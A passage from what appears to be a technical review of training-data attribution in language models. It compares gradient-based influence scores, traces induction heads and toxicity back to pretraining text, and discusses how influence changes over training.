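The decline with $N$ has more than one possible cause. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so as the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the number of times the model read each document fell from 200 to four. TRAK's decline also depends on compression. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 as $N$ grew. Removing TRAK's probability weighting hardly helped at either gradient size.

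### Log-odds gradients and the highest-scoring tokens

A document's score is the sum or average of its tokens' scores. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens provided the evidence for a fact. In one depot document, item names scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, queue names scored highest, and the same document ranked 12th.

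Hundreds of irrelevant token scores swamp the few that matter, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution. To address it, they replace cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients, which removes the $1-p$ factor, and average only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. Cosine similarity has no entries for the top ten tokens because they didn't calculate token scores for it.

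| Task and score | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions: cosine | 0.08 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors: dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors: cosine | 0.04 | – | 0.44 | – |
| With distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
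| Depot rules: dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Depot rules: cosine | 0.05 | – | 0.23 | – |
| Depot rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The cosine rows are the most relevant to the search of OPT's data. On the function task, changing the loss raised the recall of cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.99 without selecting tokens. This is strong evidence that scaling the texts' vectors to the same length doesn't correct how tokens are weighted within each text.

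Part of the failure with distractors has a simpler cause, which is their length. Averaging over all tokens favours the distractors because they are only about 12 tokens long, while the real documents have more than 200. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85. Han and colleagues used windows of equal length, so their search didn't have this problem.

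The $1-p$ factor probably has a smaller effect on pretraining data than on the benchmark. In the distractor version, the fine-tuned models had practically memorised the real documents, giving their tokens an average probability of over 0.99, compared with roughly 0.8 for the distractors. A language model rarely assigns such high probabilities to a web page it has seen once or twice. The remedy also has limits. In the depot task, where the documents contain their evidence in more places, even the best gradient method found only about half of the documents.

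Yu and colleagues also tested their remedy on a smaller model, mT5-small, trained on about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for 50 facts, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on those facts fell. Changing to log-odds increased the fall from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for the dot product. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

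The retraining result matters more for few-shot ability than the recall figures do, because it measures how the text affected the model. Removing every example that stated one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The examples ranked highest by log-odds included some that taught the general pattern of answers to a kind of question, and removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind. Cross-entropy had ranked many of these examples too low.

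### Irrelevant tokens in scores for toxicity

Dilution also occurs when researchers trace a general tendency instead of a fact. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the text that made a small language model produce toxic sentences. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, averaged the gradients of many toxic completions into a single query, and scored every training document with EK-FAC. This design is similar to that of the OPT search.

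Removing the top tenth of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues found that many high-scoring documents contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and "the". Matlin and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of a high rank that the document scores had mixed together: function words, stray outlier tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages.

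To separate them, Coalson and colleagues first subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from the query, which removes much of what all sentences share. They then scored individual tokens and kept the top 1 per cent. They prioritised documents with many such tokens, reasoning that a lone high score is more likely to be spurious. Finally, they added the token on either side of each selected one and stopped when they had 2 per cent of the training data.

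Coalson and colleagues penalised the model during retraining for predicting the selected tokens. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic fell from 56 to 5 per cent. The penalty accounts for some of this improvement, so the result doesn't measure the token scores alone. In a more informative test on the larger Pythia-410M, they left the selected tokens out of the loss, and the share fell from about 58 to 26 per cent. Replacing every document that a toxicity classifier flagged reduced it only to 33 per cent.

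These results show that a document's score can come largely from tokens unrelated to the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the method favours rare text, since "the" is an extremely common word. Coalson and colleagues also report that some high-scoring outliers remained after all their corrections, including documents that consist mostly of repeated tokens.

### What this means for the rare tokens in OPT's data

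The $1-p$ factor may have caused the finding about rare tokens, but this is an inference from how the score works, and nobody has shown it. OPT probably predicts the first appearance of a rare token badly, so that token contributes heavily to its text's gradient. If a text's useful tokens are also its hard ones, the text ranks higher than an equally useful text that OPT has already learned. The selected set could then contain more rare tokens than average even if rarity does not improve few-shot ability.

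A related effect could explain the low information gain of the selected text. If distant context raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.95, the gain is 2.25 nats, but the token's weight in the gradient is only 0.05. The search would therefore tend to miss text in which OPT already uses distant context well, which might include the text from which it learned to do so.

The inference has a gap, however, because hard tokens unrelated to the query pull a text's gradient away from the query's and lower the cosine, as in the first row of the two-token example. The score favours rare words only if their gradients match the query's better than those of easier tokens do, and nobody has measured whether this is the case. Han and colleagues presume that the selected text is harder to predict than random text, but they don't report its loss.

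Defenders of the score can also reply that training itself uses cross-entropy. When a model trains on a text, badly predicted tokens cause most of the change to the weights, so a score that emphasises those tokens describes the training step correctly. On this view, the emphasis on rare tokens isn't an artefact. Han and colleagues trained OPT further on the selected text and saw clear improvements on some tasks, which supports the reply. A log-odds score would have estimated the effect of that training less accurately.

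Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, give a reason to doubt part of this reply. They tried to trace private information that a model revealed back to its training texts, and influence functions repeatedly picked out texts containing tokens with very large gradients. Retraining without some of those texts hardly changed the model. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the error in the estimated effect of removing an image grew in proportion to the size of its gradient. Giving less weight to tokens with large gradients improved their tracing, but adjusting whole texts didn't work well enough. A hard token can therefore cause a large change in one training step without having much effect on the final model.

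The reply also addresses only the effect a text would have on further training. A token that OPT now predicts with a probability of 0.99 may have had a probability of 0.05 early in training, when it contributed 95 times as much to the gradient by the same calculation. *TAKE* (2026), a study of how to shrink text datasets, calls a version of this problem "hard-sample bias". By the end of training, clean examples have gradients close to zero, so noisy or difficult ones dominate the scores. A search that uses only the finished model could therefore largely miss text that thoroughly taught OPT to use examples.

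### Controls that could settle the question

Han and colleagues compared the selected text with random text, which may have been easier to predict. A better comparison would match each selected window with a random window on which OPT has the same average loss. The two windows should preferably also have a similar mix of easy and hard tokens, because a few very hard tokens can produce the same average loss as many moderately hard ones. This matching requires no gradients for the random text, only the probabilities that OPT assigns to its tokens.

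If the selected text still had more rare tokens than text matched for difficulty, difficulty couldn't be the whole explanation. If the difference disappeared, difficulty could explain the finding about rare tokens. But difficulty might itself help the model, so researchers should also train OPT on the matched text and measure its few-shot accuracy. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the selected text, the gradient search would have added nothing beyond finding difficult text. If it didn't rise, the selected text must have some useful property besides difficulty.

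Repeating the search with log-odds gradients would test the weighting more directly, and would take about as much compute as the original search. If the new selection still contained more rare tokens and improved few-shot accuracy, the $1-p$ factor couldn't have caused the pattern. If accuracy still improved but the excess of rare tokens disappeared, the original score probably caused that excess.

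A failure to improve accuracy would be harder to interpret. Log-odds gradients give memorized boilerplate about as much weight as text the model is still learning, and further training on boilerplate changes the model very little. To find out whether the newly selected text had mattered earlier, researchers would have to remove it from the corpus and train a model from scratch. This is feasible for a small model but would take much more compute for one the size of OPT-6.7B.

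## Tracing induction heads back to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan retrained small Pythia models on altered data to find out which texts help build induction heads, the attention heads that copy from earlier in the context. These heads form within the first 2,000 training steps, so each test took little compute. Their method, mechanistic data attribution, estimates which texts strengthen a single attention head, whereas the search of OPT's data looked for texts that improve few-shot answers. The researchers presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

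### Scoring texts for a single attention head

The researchers first had to find an induction head. They drew a block of 8 to 20 random tokens, repeated it once, and recorded where each head attended. For a block of length $s$, a head's prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $k$ when it is at position $j$. Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$. An induction head should attend to position $i+1$, which holds the token that came next the first time, and a head that always did so would score 1. Chen, Luo and Pan averaged the score over 100 such sequences and chose the strongest induction head in each model.

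The score stays near 0.1 early in training and then climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. The analysis covered only the texts that the model read around this climb. Every text in that window was scored, because a random sample could have missed a few rare but important ones.

They then adapted the influence function to the head. They used only the weights of that head, which are its query and key matrices (these determine where it attends) and its value and output matrices (these determine what it passes on). They also replaced the query's loss with a probe, a direct measurement of what the head does on random repeated sequences:

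$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)}\cdot u\big(y_t^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of sequences and $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$. The token $y_t$ is the one that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current token, and $u(y_t)$ is the vector the model uses to calculate that token's logit. The dot product is therefore the amount that the head directly adds to the logit of the token it ought to copy. A training text $z$ gets the score

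$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top \hat H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

with all gradients limited to the head's weights and $\hat H$ estimated by EK-FAC. Since a higher $f$ means more copying, a positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the head.

These scores cover only one attention head, unlike Grosse and colleagues' scores, which covered only feed-forward weights. They also leave out indirect effects. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position, but the scores don't count how a text helps the induction head by building the previous-token head. Chen, Luo and Pan ran separate searches for previous-token heads, using attention to the preceding token as the probe.

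The probe consists of repeated random tokens, so the search is likely to favour repetitive text. Retraining can show whether the text it finds builds the head, but the researchers also used repeated random tokens to measure the result. Their results therefore cover exact copying, but not the looser matching that an induction head would need to connect a headline about Apple with one about Microsoft.

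### Removing and repeating the influential texts

Chen, Luo and Pan trained four Pythia models from scratch, using the original settings and data order but saving checkpoints more often. They ran a removal test, in which they blocked the highest-scoring texts from changing the weights, and a repetition test, in which they inserted extra copies of those texts at an early step. The table gives the set-up for induction heads.

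| Model | Training steps searched | Texts scored | Texts removed | Texts repeated | Step of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 600 |

In every model, the removed texts made up just under 10 per cent of the texts scored. The repeated texts did too, except in the 160M model, where they made up 12 per cent.

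Removing the high-scoring texts made the induction heads form later or weakened them during the window, and repeating the texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random texts had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped briefly after the insertion before it rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of faster formation.

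The models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed the texts, repeated them or left the data unchanged. The texts therefore affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

A head can attend to the right place without affecting the model's prediction, so Chen, Luo and Pan also disabled the head in the 14M model. They showed the model a random pattern of three tokens, then some other text, then the first two tokens of the pattern, and measured how far the logit of the third token fell without the head. This measure ranked the retrained models in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

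They also compared the high-scoring texts with other repetitive texts that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and matched them in subject area and entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are). These control texts had less effect on the head than the high-scoring texts did. This control is stricter than random text, which was the only control in the OPT study. The result shows that the influence score detects something that simple counts of repeated phrases miss, though the study doesn't identify what.

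### What the influential texts look like

The researchers read examples from the top 0.1 per cent of texts for the 14M model. One is an XML file of colour settings for a computer terminal, in which long strings of encoded data recur almost unchanged under each colour's name. Another is a list of law degrees at a Romanian university, in which the rows repeat the same coordinates and the same web link of several hundred characters. They also found PHP code, a question about topology full of LaTeX commands, and a page that consists of "Aczg" repeated over and over.

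Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities that help explain why such texts would train an induction head. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If four tokens in a ten-token text are repeats, and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. In ordinary prose, "the" recurs often but is usually followed by a different word, so copying the word that followed it last time would usually be wrong. In the "Aczg" page, both quantities are close to 1, so training rewards the model for copying at nearly every token.

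Chen, Luo and Pan also searched for texts that influence induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, though they didn't retrain these models. Many of the top texts repeat a template and change part of it. One lists the episodes of a television series, another gives a number for each month, and a third contains variations on a search query. These texts look more like few-shot prompts than the "Aczg" page does, and they resemble the parallel structures whose corruption lowered GPT-2's few-shot accuracy. They might reflect a more flexible kind of copying in larger models. But OLMo-2 and Pythia were trained on different corpora, and a few printed examples can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

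In the 14M model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their high-influence texts with each other, but far fewer with three arbitrary heads of other kinds. The researchers also took the top 100,000 texts for one induction head and scored them again for every head in the model. The scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most others. Removing or repeating one induction head's texts also changed the strength of the other induction heads.

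The difference between heads matters because gradient searches may favour text that is difficult for the model, whatever the query. If difficulty alone explained the ranking, the same texts should rank highly for all kinds of head. Difficulty could still affect which repetitive texts rank highest.

The 160M model responded less uniformly to the changed data. Some heads weakened, one losing 0.26 of its induction score, while others grew stronger. Larger models may be able to shift copying from one head to another, which would make a search based on a single head less informative.

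Influence was moderately concentrated. Among texts with positive scores in the 14M model, the top 10 per cent accounted for up to half of the total influence. Some texts had negative scores, meaning the method predicts that they weaken copying, but the total positive influence was larger.

### When the influential texts appear

Chen, Luo and Pan divided the window into intervals of 100 steps and found that high-influence texts were spread evenly across them, with about the same scores in each interval. They found no sign that the abrupt formation of induction heads followed an unusual batch of repetitive text.

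To test whether the texts were interchangeable, they took the high-influence texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M model's training and replaced them with high-influence texts from other periods. Texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 all worked well. When they used random texts instead, the induction score differed by more than three standard errors.

In another run, they prevented a random 95 per cent of the texts in the window from changing the weights. The induction score still rose noticeably. The researchers conclude that the model gradually picks up what it needs from ordinary data, and that high-influence texts speed this up because they contain more of it.

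### Synthetic text

If structure matters more than content, artificial text with the same structure should also speed up the formation of induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan gave the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and had it describe their patterns, which produced about 900 distinct templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs that generated new text from the templates, and the researchers inserted this text into the training of all four models. The table gives the induction score at the end of the window.

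| Model | Synthetic texts inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

Templates from the 14M model helped a model more than ten times its size. Templates from the 160M model's own influential texts raised its score only from 0.508 to 0.521. The researchers infer that the same structures drive induction heads at every size they tested. The increases are consistent, but each is only about 0.05, and the comparison has no error ranges. It also lacks a simpler kind of synthetic text, such as random strings repeated once, so it doesn't show how much the 900 templates contributed.

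In the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence text when the researchers inserted 50,000 texts or fewer, but natural text worked better at 100,000, perhaps because the generated texts had become too alike. Natural text had more effect when they spread it over 500 steps than when they inserted it all at once. In three models, adding synthetic text did not detectably change the loss on Wikipedia articles or the recall of facts.

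### Changes in the ICL score

Chen, Luo and Pan used the same retraining runs to test whether induction heads improve in-context learning. They measured a version of the ICL score, the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, on Wikipedia text. Removing the influential texts weakened the heads and worsened the score, while repeating the texts improved both. They call this direct causal evidence of a link between induction heads and in-context learning.

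The experiment shows that the choice of texts caused both changes. It is weaker evidence that the heads caused the change in the score because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same texts could have affected other parts of the model. This is more of a concern because Yin and Steinhardt found that, in fully trained models with fewer than 160 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the ICL score about as little as disabling random heads. Chen, Luo and Pan studied models of roughly this size but much earlier in training, when induction heads may have mattered more.

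The ICL score also does not measure few-shot accuracy. It compares the loss at different positions in ordinary text, without a set task or solved examples. Because it is a difference between two losses, it can improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues noticed that disabling most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attributed this to the damaged model predicting some tokens badly at first, which leaves more for the context to correct.

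Şahin and colleagues provide the clearest example of the ICL score not matching few-shot ability. They trained a model with little incentive to copy, and its ICL score worsened during training, while the ordinary model's score improved abruptly. Yet both models learned at about the same time to answer few-shot prompts whose examples don't contain the right answer. By the end of training, the model with little incentive to copy averaged 22.1 per cent on these prompts, compared with 15.1 per cent for the ordinary model.

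When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that simple copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the model trained without copying did no worse. Most of the usual score therefore reflects copying. Removing the incentive to copy also mattered more than reducing the number of training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy, and the model trained without copying reached 13.3 per cent. A model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5 per cent.

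So when Chen, Luo and Pan found that repetitive text changed induction heads and the ICL score together, they were largely measuring copying in two ways. They would have had to test the retrained models on few-shot tasks to connect their texts to few-shot ability.

### Adding copied strings without improving few-shot accuracy

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) measured few-shot accuracy after adding text designed to train induction heads. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, the public corpus also used to train Pythia. They mixed in snippets made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again, so a model can predict nearly every token in the second half by copying from the first.

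At the start of training, a natural text had a 50 per cent chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Over the whole run, the model saw about one snippet for every four natural texts. In other versions, the second half of the snippet was in reverse order, or the order varied at random. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, with the same compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

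Sabry and Belz tested the finished models on 14 standard benchmarks, with three examples per prompt. They also tested them on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples per prompt. Finally, they measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on natural text. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Test | Model | Natural text only | With forward copies | With reversed copies | With a mixture |
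|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (%) | 130M | 22.7 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| | 500M | 23.6 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| | 1B | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Simple tasks (%) | 130M | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| | 500M | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity | 130M | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| | 500M | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| | 1B | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

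The benchmark results differ little, but they are not very informative because models this small are close to guessing on many of the tasks. On the simple tasks, the snippets clearly lowered the largest model's scores. Even its accuracy at choosing the first of three items, which only requires copying a word from the prompt, fell from 69.4 per cent with natural text to 52.4 per cent with forward copies.

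Many extra opportunities to copy did not make up for the natural text they replaced, but this doesn't show that practice at copying is harmful. Reversed copies lowered the 1B model's average on the simple tasks about as much as forward copies did, and all three kinds of snippet raised its perplexity by the same amount. The loss of natural text would explain this pattern, and Sabry and Belz mention it as a possible cause.

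In their summary, Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increase the activity of induction heads, but their detailed results are more mixed. In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. In the 1B model, 12 of the selected heads had a positive copying score with natural text, but only 6 did with forward copies.

They also disabled the strongest induction head in each layer to test how much the models relied on them. In the 1B model trained on natural text, the average score on the simple tasks fell by 19.5 per cent of its value, compared with 14.5 per cent in the model trained with forward copies. Disabling random heads lowered the averages by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent respectively. Sabry and Belz conclude that stronger signs of a mechanism don't mean that a model depends on it more.

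This evidence is suggestive at 1B parameters and much weaker at 130M, where disabling random heads in the natural-text model raised the average by 17 per cent. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz didn't exempt function-vector heads, so part of the decline may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads.

The results are compatible with those of Chen, Luo and Pan, who watched induction heads as they formed and found that the retrained models ended up with similar scores. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, by which time an early advantage could have disappeared. Their snippets also lack the variety of natural high-influence text. Together, the studies support the claim that repetitive text makes induction heads form sooner, but not the claim that it improves few-shot learning.

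Testing Chen, Luo and Pan's own models on few-shot tasks might not have settled the matter, because those models may be too small. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the labels among the examples in the prompt, their 130M model's average on the simple tasks barely changed, from 5.3 to 5.4 per cent, while their 1B model's fell from 20.0 to 17.4 per cent. The 130M model seems to learn almost nothing from which label goes with which input.

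### Comparison with the texts found in OPT

Han and colleagues' measurements don't rule out repetition in the supportive texts they found in OPT's pretraining data. These texts initially seem the opposite of repeated gibberish, because the researchers describe them as having more rare tokens, less burstiness and less to gain from long context.

Their Zipf coefficient is equally low for a text with no repetition and for one that only repeats the same few tokens, so the "Aczg" page would resemble OPT's supportive texts by this measure.

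The page could also have the same low information gain from long context. "Aczg" recurs every few tokens, so a short context is enough to predict the next one, and a thousand more tokens add almost nothing. The list of law degrees is different because its long web link recurs only after several hundred characters, so a short context may not reach the previous copy. The information gain for repetitive text therefore depends on the distance between repeats.

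The searches could also have found different texts in the same corpus because they scored texts at different stages of training. Han and colleagues compared gradients in a finished model, which already copies well. Tokens that a model predicts well contribute little to a text's gradient, so their search could have missed the texts that taught OPT to copy. Chen, Luo and Pan scored texts while the heads were still forming, when tokens that could be copied were harder for the model to predict.

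The amount of repetition also affects the two scores differently. Chen, Luo and Pan did not scale gradients to the same length, so a text with hundreds of opportunities to copy can score much higher than one with a few. The cosine score in the OPT study removes that advantage. Han and colleagues also scored windows in groups of four, which could hide a single repetitive window, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan scored each Pythia sequence separately.

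The corpora also differ. The Pile contains a great deal of code and LaTeX from GitHub, Stack Exchange and scientific papers. OPT's training data includes only part of the Pile and omits those sections, so the OPT search had far fewer such texts to find.

The difference in queries may matter most. Han and colleagues searched for texts that help a model choose the right label, while Chen, Luo and Pan searched for texts that help one head copy a random token. If few-shot ability in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt found, the two searches should return different texts even if both work perfectly.

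So the two sets of findings don't contradict each other, although two of the interpretations are in tension. Han and colleagues suggest that supportive texts contain earlier passages that mislead the model, so it has to learn which parts of its context to trust. In the texts that most influence induction heads, earlier passages are almost always a reliable guide. A model may need both kinds of practice, perhaps at different stages of training, but neither study tested this.

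A direct comparison would require no training. Researchers could calculate the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs in OPT's selected texts and in random ones, as well as the Zipf coefficient and information gain of the texts that most influence induction heads. If OPT's selected texts contained more reliable repetition than random text, both searches would have found the same kind of material but described it differently. If they contained less, the texts that improve few-shot answers in a finished model would differ from those that first teach a model to copy.

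## How a document's influence changes during training

A text can help build an ability and still score low when it is scored with the finished model, because that model may have nothing left to learn from it. Han and colleagues scored OPT's pretraining texts only at the end of training, and they acknowledge this limitation.

A component that a text helped to build may not last. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified induction heads separately at each checkpoint in models with about 1 billion parameters, instead of tracing the final heads backwards. The set of heads at formation overlapped the final set by only about a third. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation scored 165 and 156 on the study's measure of selectivity, but only 3 and 1 by the end of training. A search that starts from the final model's induction heads could therefore miss the texts that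 helped to build the first ones.

### How later texts wear down an earlier one

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated what would happen if training skipped a text $z$ at the one step $s$ that used it and otherwise continued in the same order. The loss on a query would change by approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

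where $\theta_T$ is the final set of weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. A positive result means that the text helped.

The product in the middle describes how later training reduces the text's effect. If $\eta_k H_k$ is 0.01 in some direction, 37 per cent of the effect in that direction remains after 100 steps, and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Later texts that resemble $z$ reduce its effect most, because they produce curvature in the directions of its gradient. An ordinary influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives two copies of a text the same score even if one was used on the first day of training and the other on the last.

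In a small digit classifier, these estimates correlated strongly with the results of actual retraining, while those from influence functions correlated very weakly. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-410M, trained on 1 per cent of the Pile. Texts from a brief period at the start of training had a large influence on the final model's general loss. Influence was low for texts from the long period that followed, then rose gradually towards the end.

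In another experiment, models were trained on batches chosen for their gradient match with held-out text. Choosing batches only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout, with less than a fifth of the computation. This supports the three-period pattern for general loss, but it doesn't show that few-shot ability follows the same pattern.

A low influence score here means that the final model would have been much the same without the document. The document may still have been the first to teach the model something that later documents would have taught it anyway. To find such a document, researchers have to measure its influence at the point in training when the model learned from it.

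### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed a score that researchers can calculate at any checkpoint, even one where the loss is nowhere near a minimum. Their method considers many weight settings near the checkpoint $\theta$, with low-loss settings more probable than high-loss ones:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2\Big)$$

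The last term keeps $w$ close to the checkpoint. Giving one text $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ adds $-\varepsilon L(z,w)$ to the exponent, which makes settings that predict $z$ well more probable. Differentiating the average loss on the query with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives the Bayesian influence function:

$$\text{BIF}(z,q) = -\text{Cov}_w\big(L(z,w),\,L(q,w)\big)$$

Suppose the loss on $z$ is 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 at three nearby settings, and the loss on the query is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The two losses rise together, with a covariance of 0.02, so the influence is −0.02, which means that more weight on $z$ would lower the query's loss. If the query's losses were in the reverse order, the influence would be +0.02 and more weight on $z$ would raise the query's loss.

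Kreer and colleagues sample nearby weight settings by starting at the checkpoint and taking small training steps with random noise added. At each step, the gradient moves the weights towards low loss, a second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. They record the loss on every training text and query along the way and calculate the covariances from these losses.

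No step requires inverting a Hessian, because the random movement of the weights has the same effect. The weights move far in flat directions and stay close to the checkpoint in steep ones. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the variance in each direction would be $1/(h + \gamma)$, where $h$ is the curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, and with $\gamma$ close to zero, the two weights would have variances of 0.01 and 1. Text A, with gradient (10, 0), would have a covariance of 0.1 with the query, and text B, with gradient (1, 1), would have 1.01, the same as their influence-function scores. On real loss surfaces, the covariance also reflects curvature changes that a quadratic leaves out.

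The method introduces sampling error. When Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random subsets of the data, the method's scores predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC scores did. The scores did worse in a fine-tuning test with Pythia-14M, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The results also depend on the step size, the noise level and $\gamma$, and nobody yet has good rules for choosing these.

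The method is more useful for following a few hundred texts across many checkpoints than for searching a large corpus. In a speed test with 400 sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models. But it needs a forward pass on every text at each sampled setting, and that test used about 2,000 settings. Scoring the 2.5 million windows of the OPT search this way would take far more computation than comparing gradients once.

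### Why influence can peak or change sign

Stagewise data attribution, a framework proposed in 2025, uses Bayesian influence functions in this way. Its theoretical basis is singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same behaviour. The argument concerns a model that has two solutions available, an old one that is simple and a new one that is more complex but has a lower loss. With $n$ training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the new solution is roughly

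$$n\,(L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}}) - (\lambda_{\text{new}}-\lambda_{\text{old}})\log n$$

where $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so the new solution eventually wins, and the change can be sudden. If the new solution lowers the loss by 0.01 and its complexity is higher by 100, the odds are even at about 117,000 examples. With 1 per cent fewer examples, they are more than 10,000 to 1 in favour of the old solution, and with 1 per cent more they favour the new one as strongly.

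Near the crossover, the probable weight settings fall into two groups. Let $\pi$ be the share in the new group, and let $\Delta_z$ and $\Delta_q$ be the changes in the losses on the text and the query from the old solution to the new one. The covariance then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Cov} = (1-\pi)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{old}} + \pi\,\text{Cov}_{\text{new}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_z\Delta_q$$

The third part is nearly zero when one solution has nearly all the probability and largest when the two solutions are equally probable. Suppose the new solution lowers both losses by 1 nat, and the two texts interfere slightly within each group, with a covariance of −0.05.

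| Share in the new group | Covariance within groups | Covariance between groups | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |

The text raises the loss on the query before the transition, lowers it sharply during the transition, and raises it again afterwards. If the new solution lowered the loss on either the text or the query but raised it on the other, the text would be most harmful at the transition.

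This argument shows how influence could peak or change sign, but it describes Bayesian updating, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through weight space. The framework's proponents call this the main gap in their theory. The sampler may also fail to reach the second group of settings, because the method is designed to keep it near the checkpoint.

### Tests in a toy network and in Pythia

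The first test used a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of eight living things, among them a dog, a cat and a sparrow. The data form a hierarchy in which animals divide into mammals and birds, and mammals divide further. Networks of this kind learn one distinction at a time. If $s_k$ is the strength of a distinction in the data, the network's knowledge of it at time $t$ is

$$g_k(t) = \frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau}-1+s_k/g_k(0)}$$

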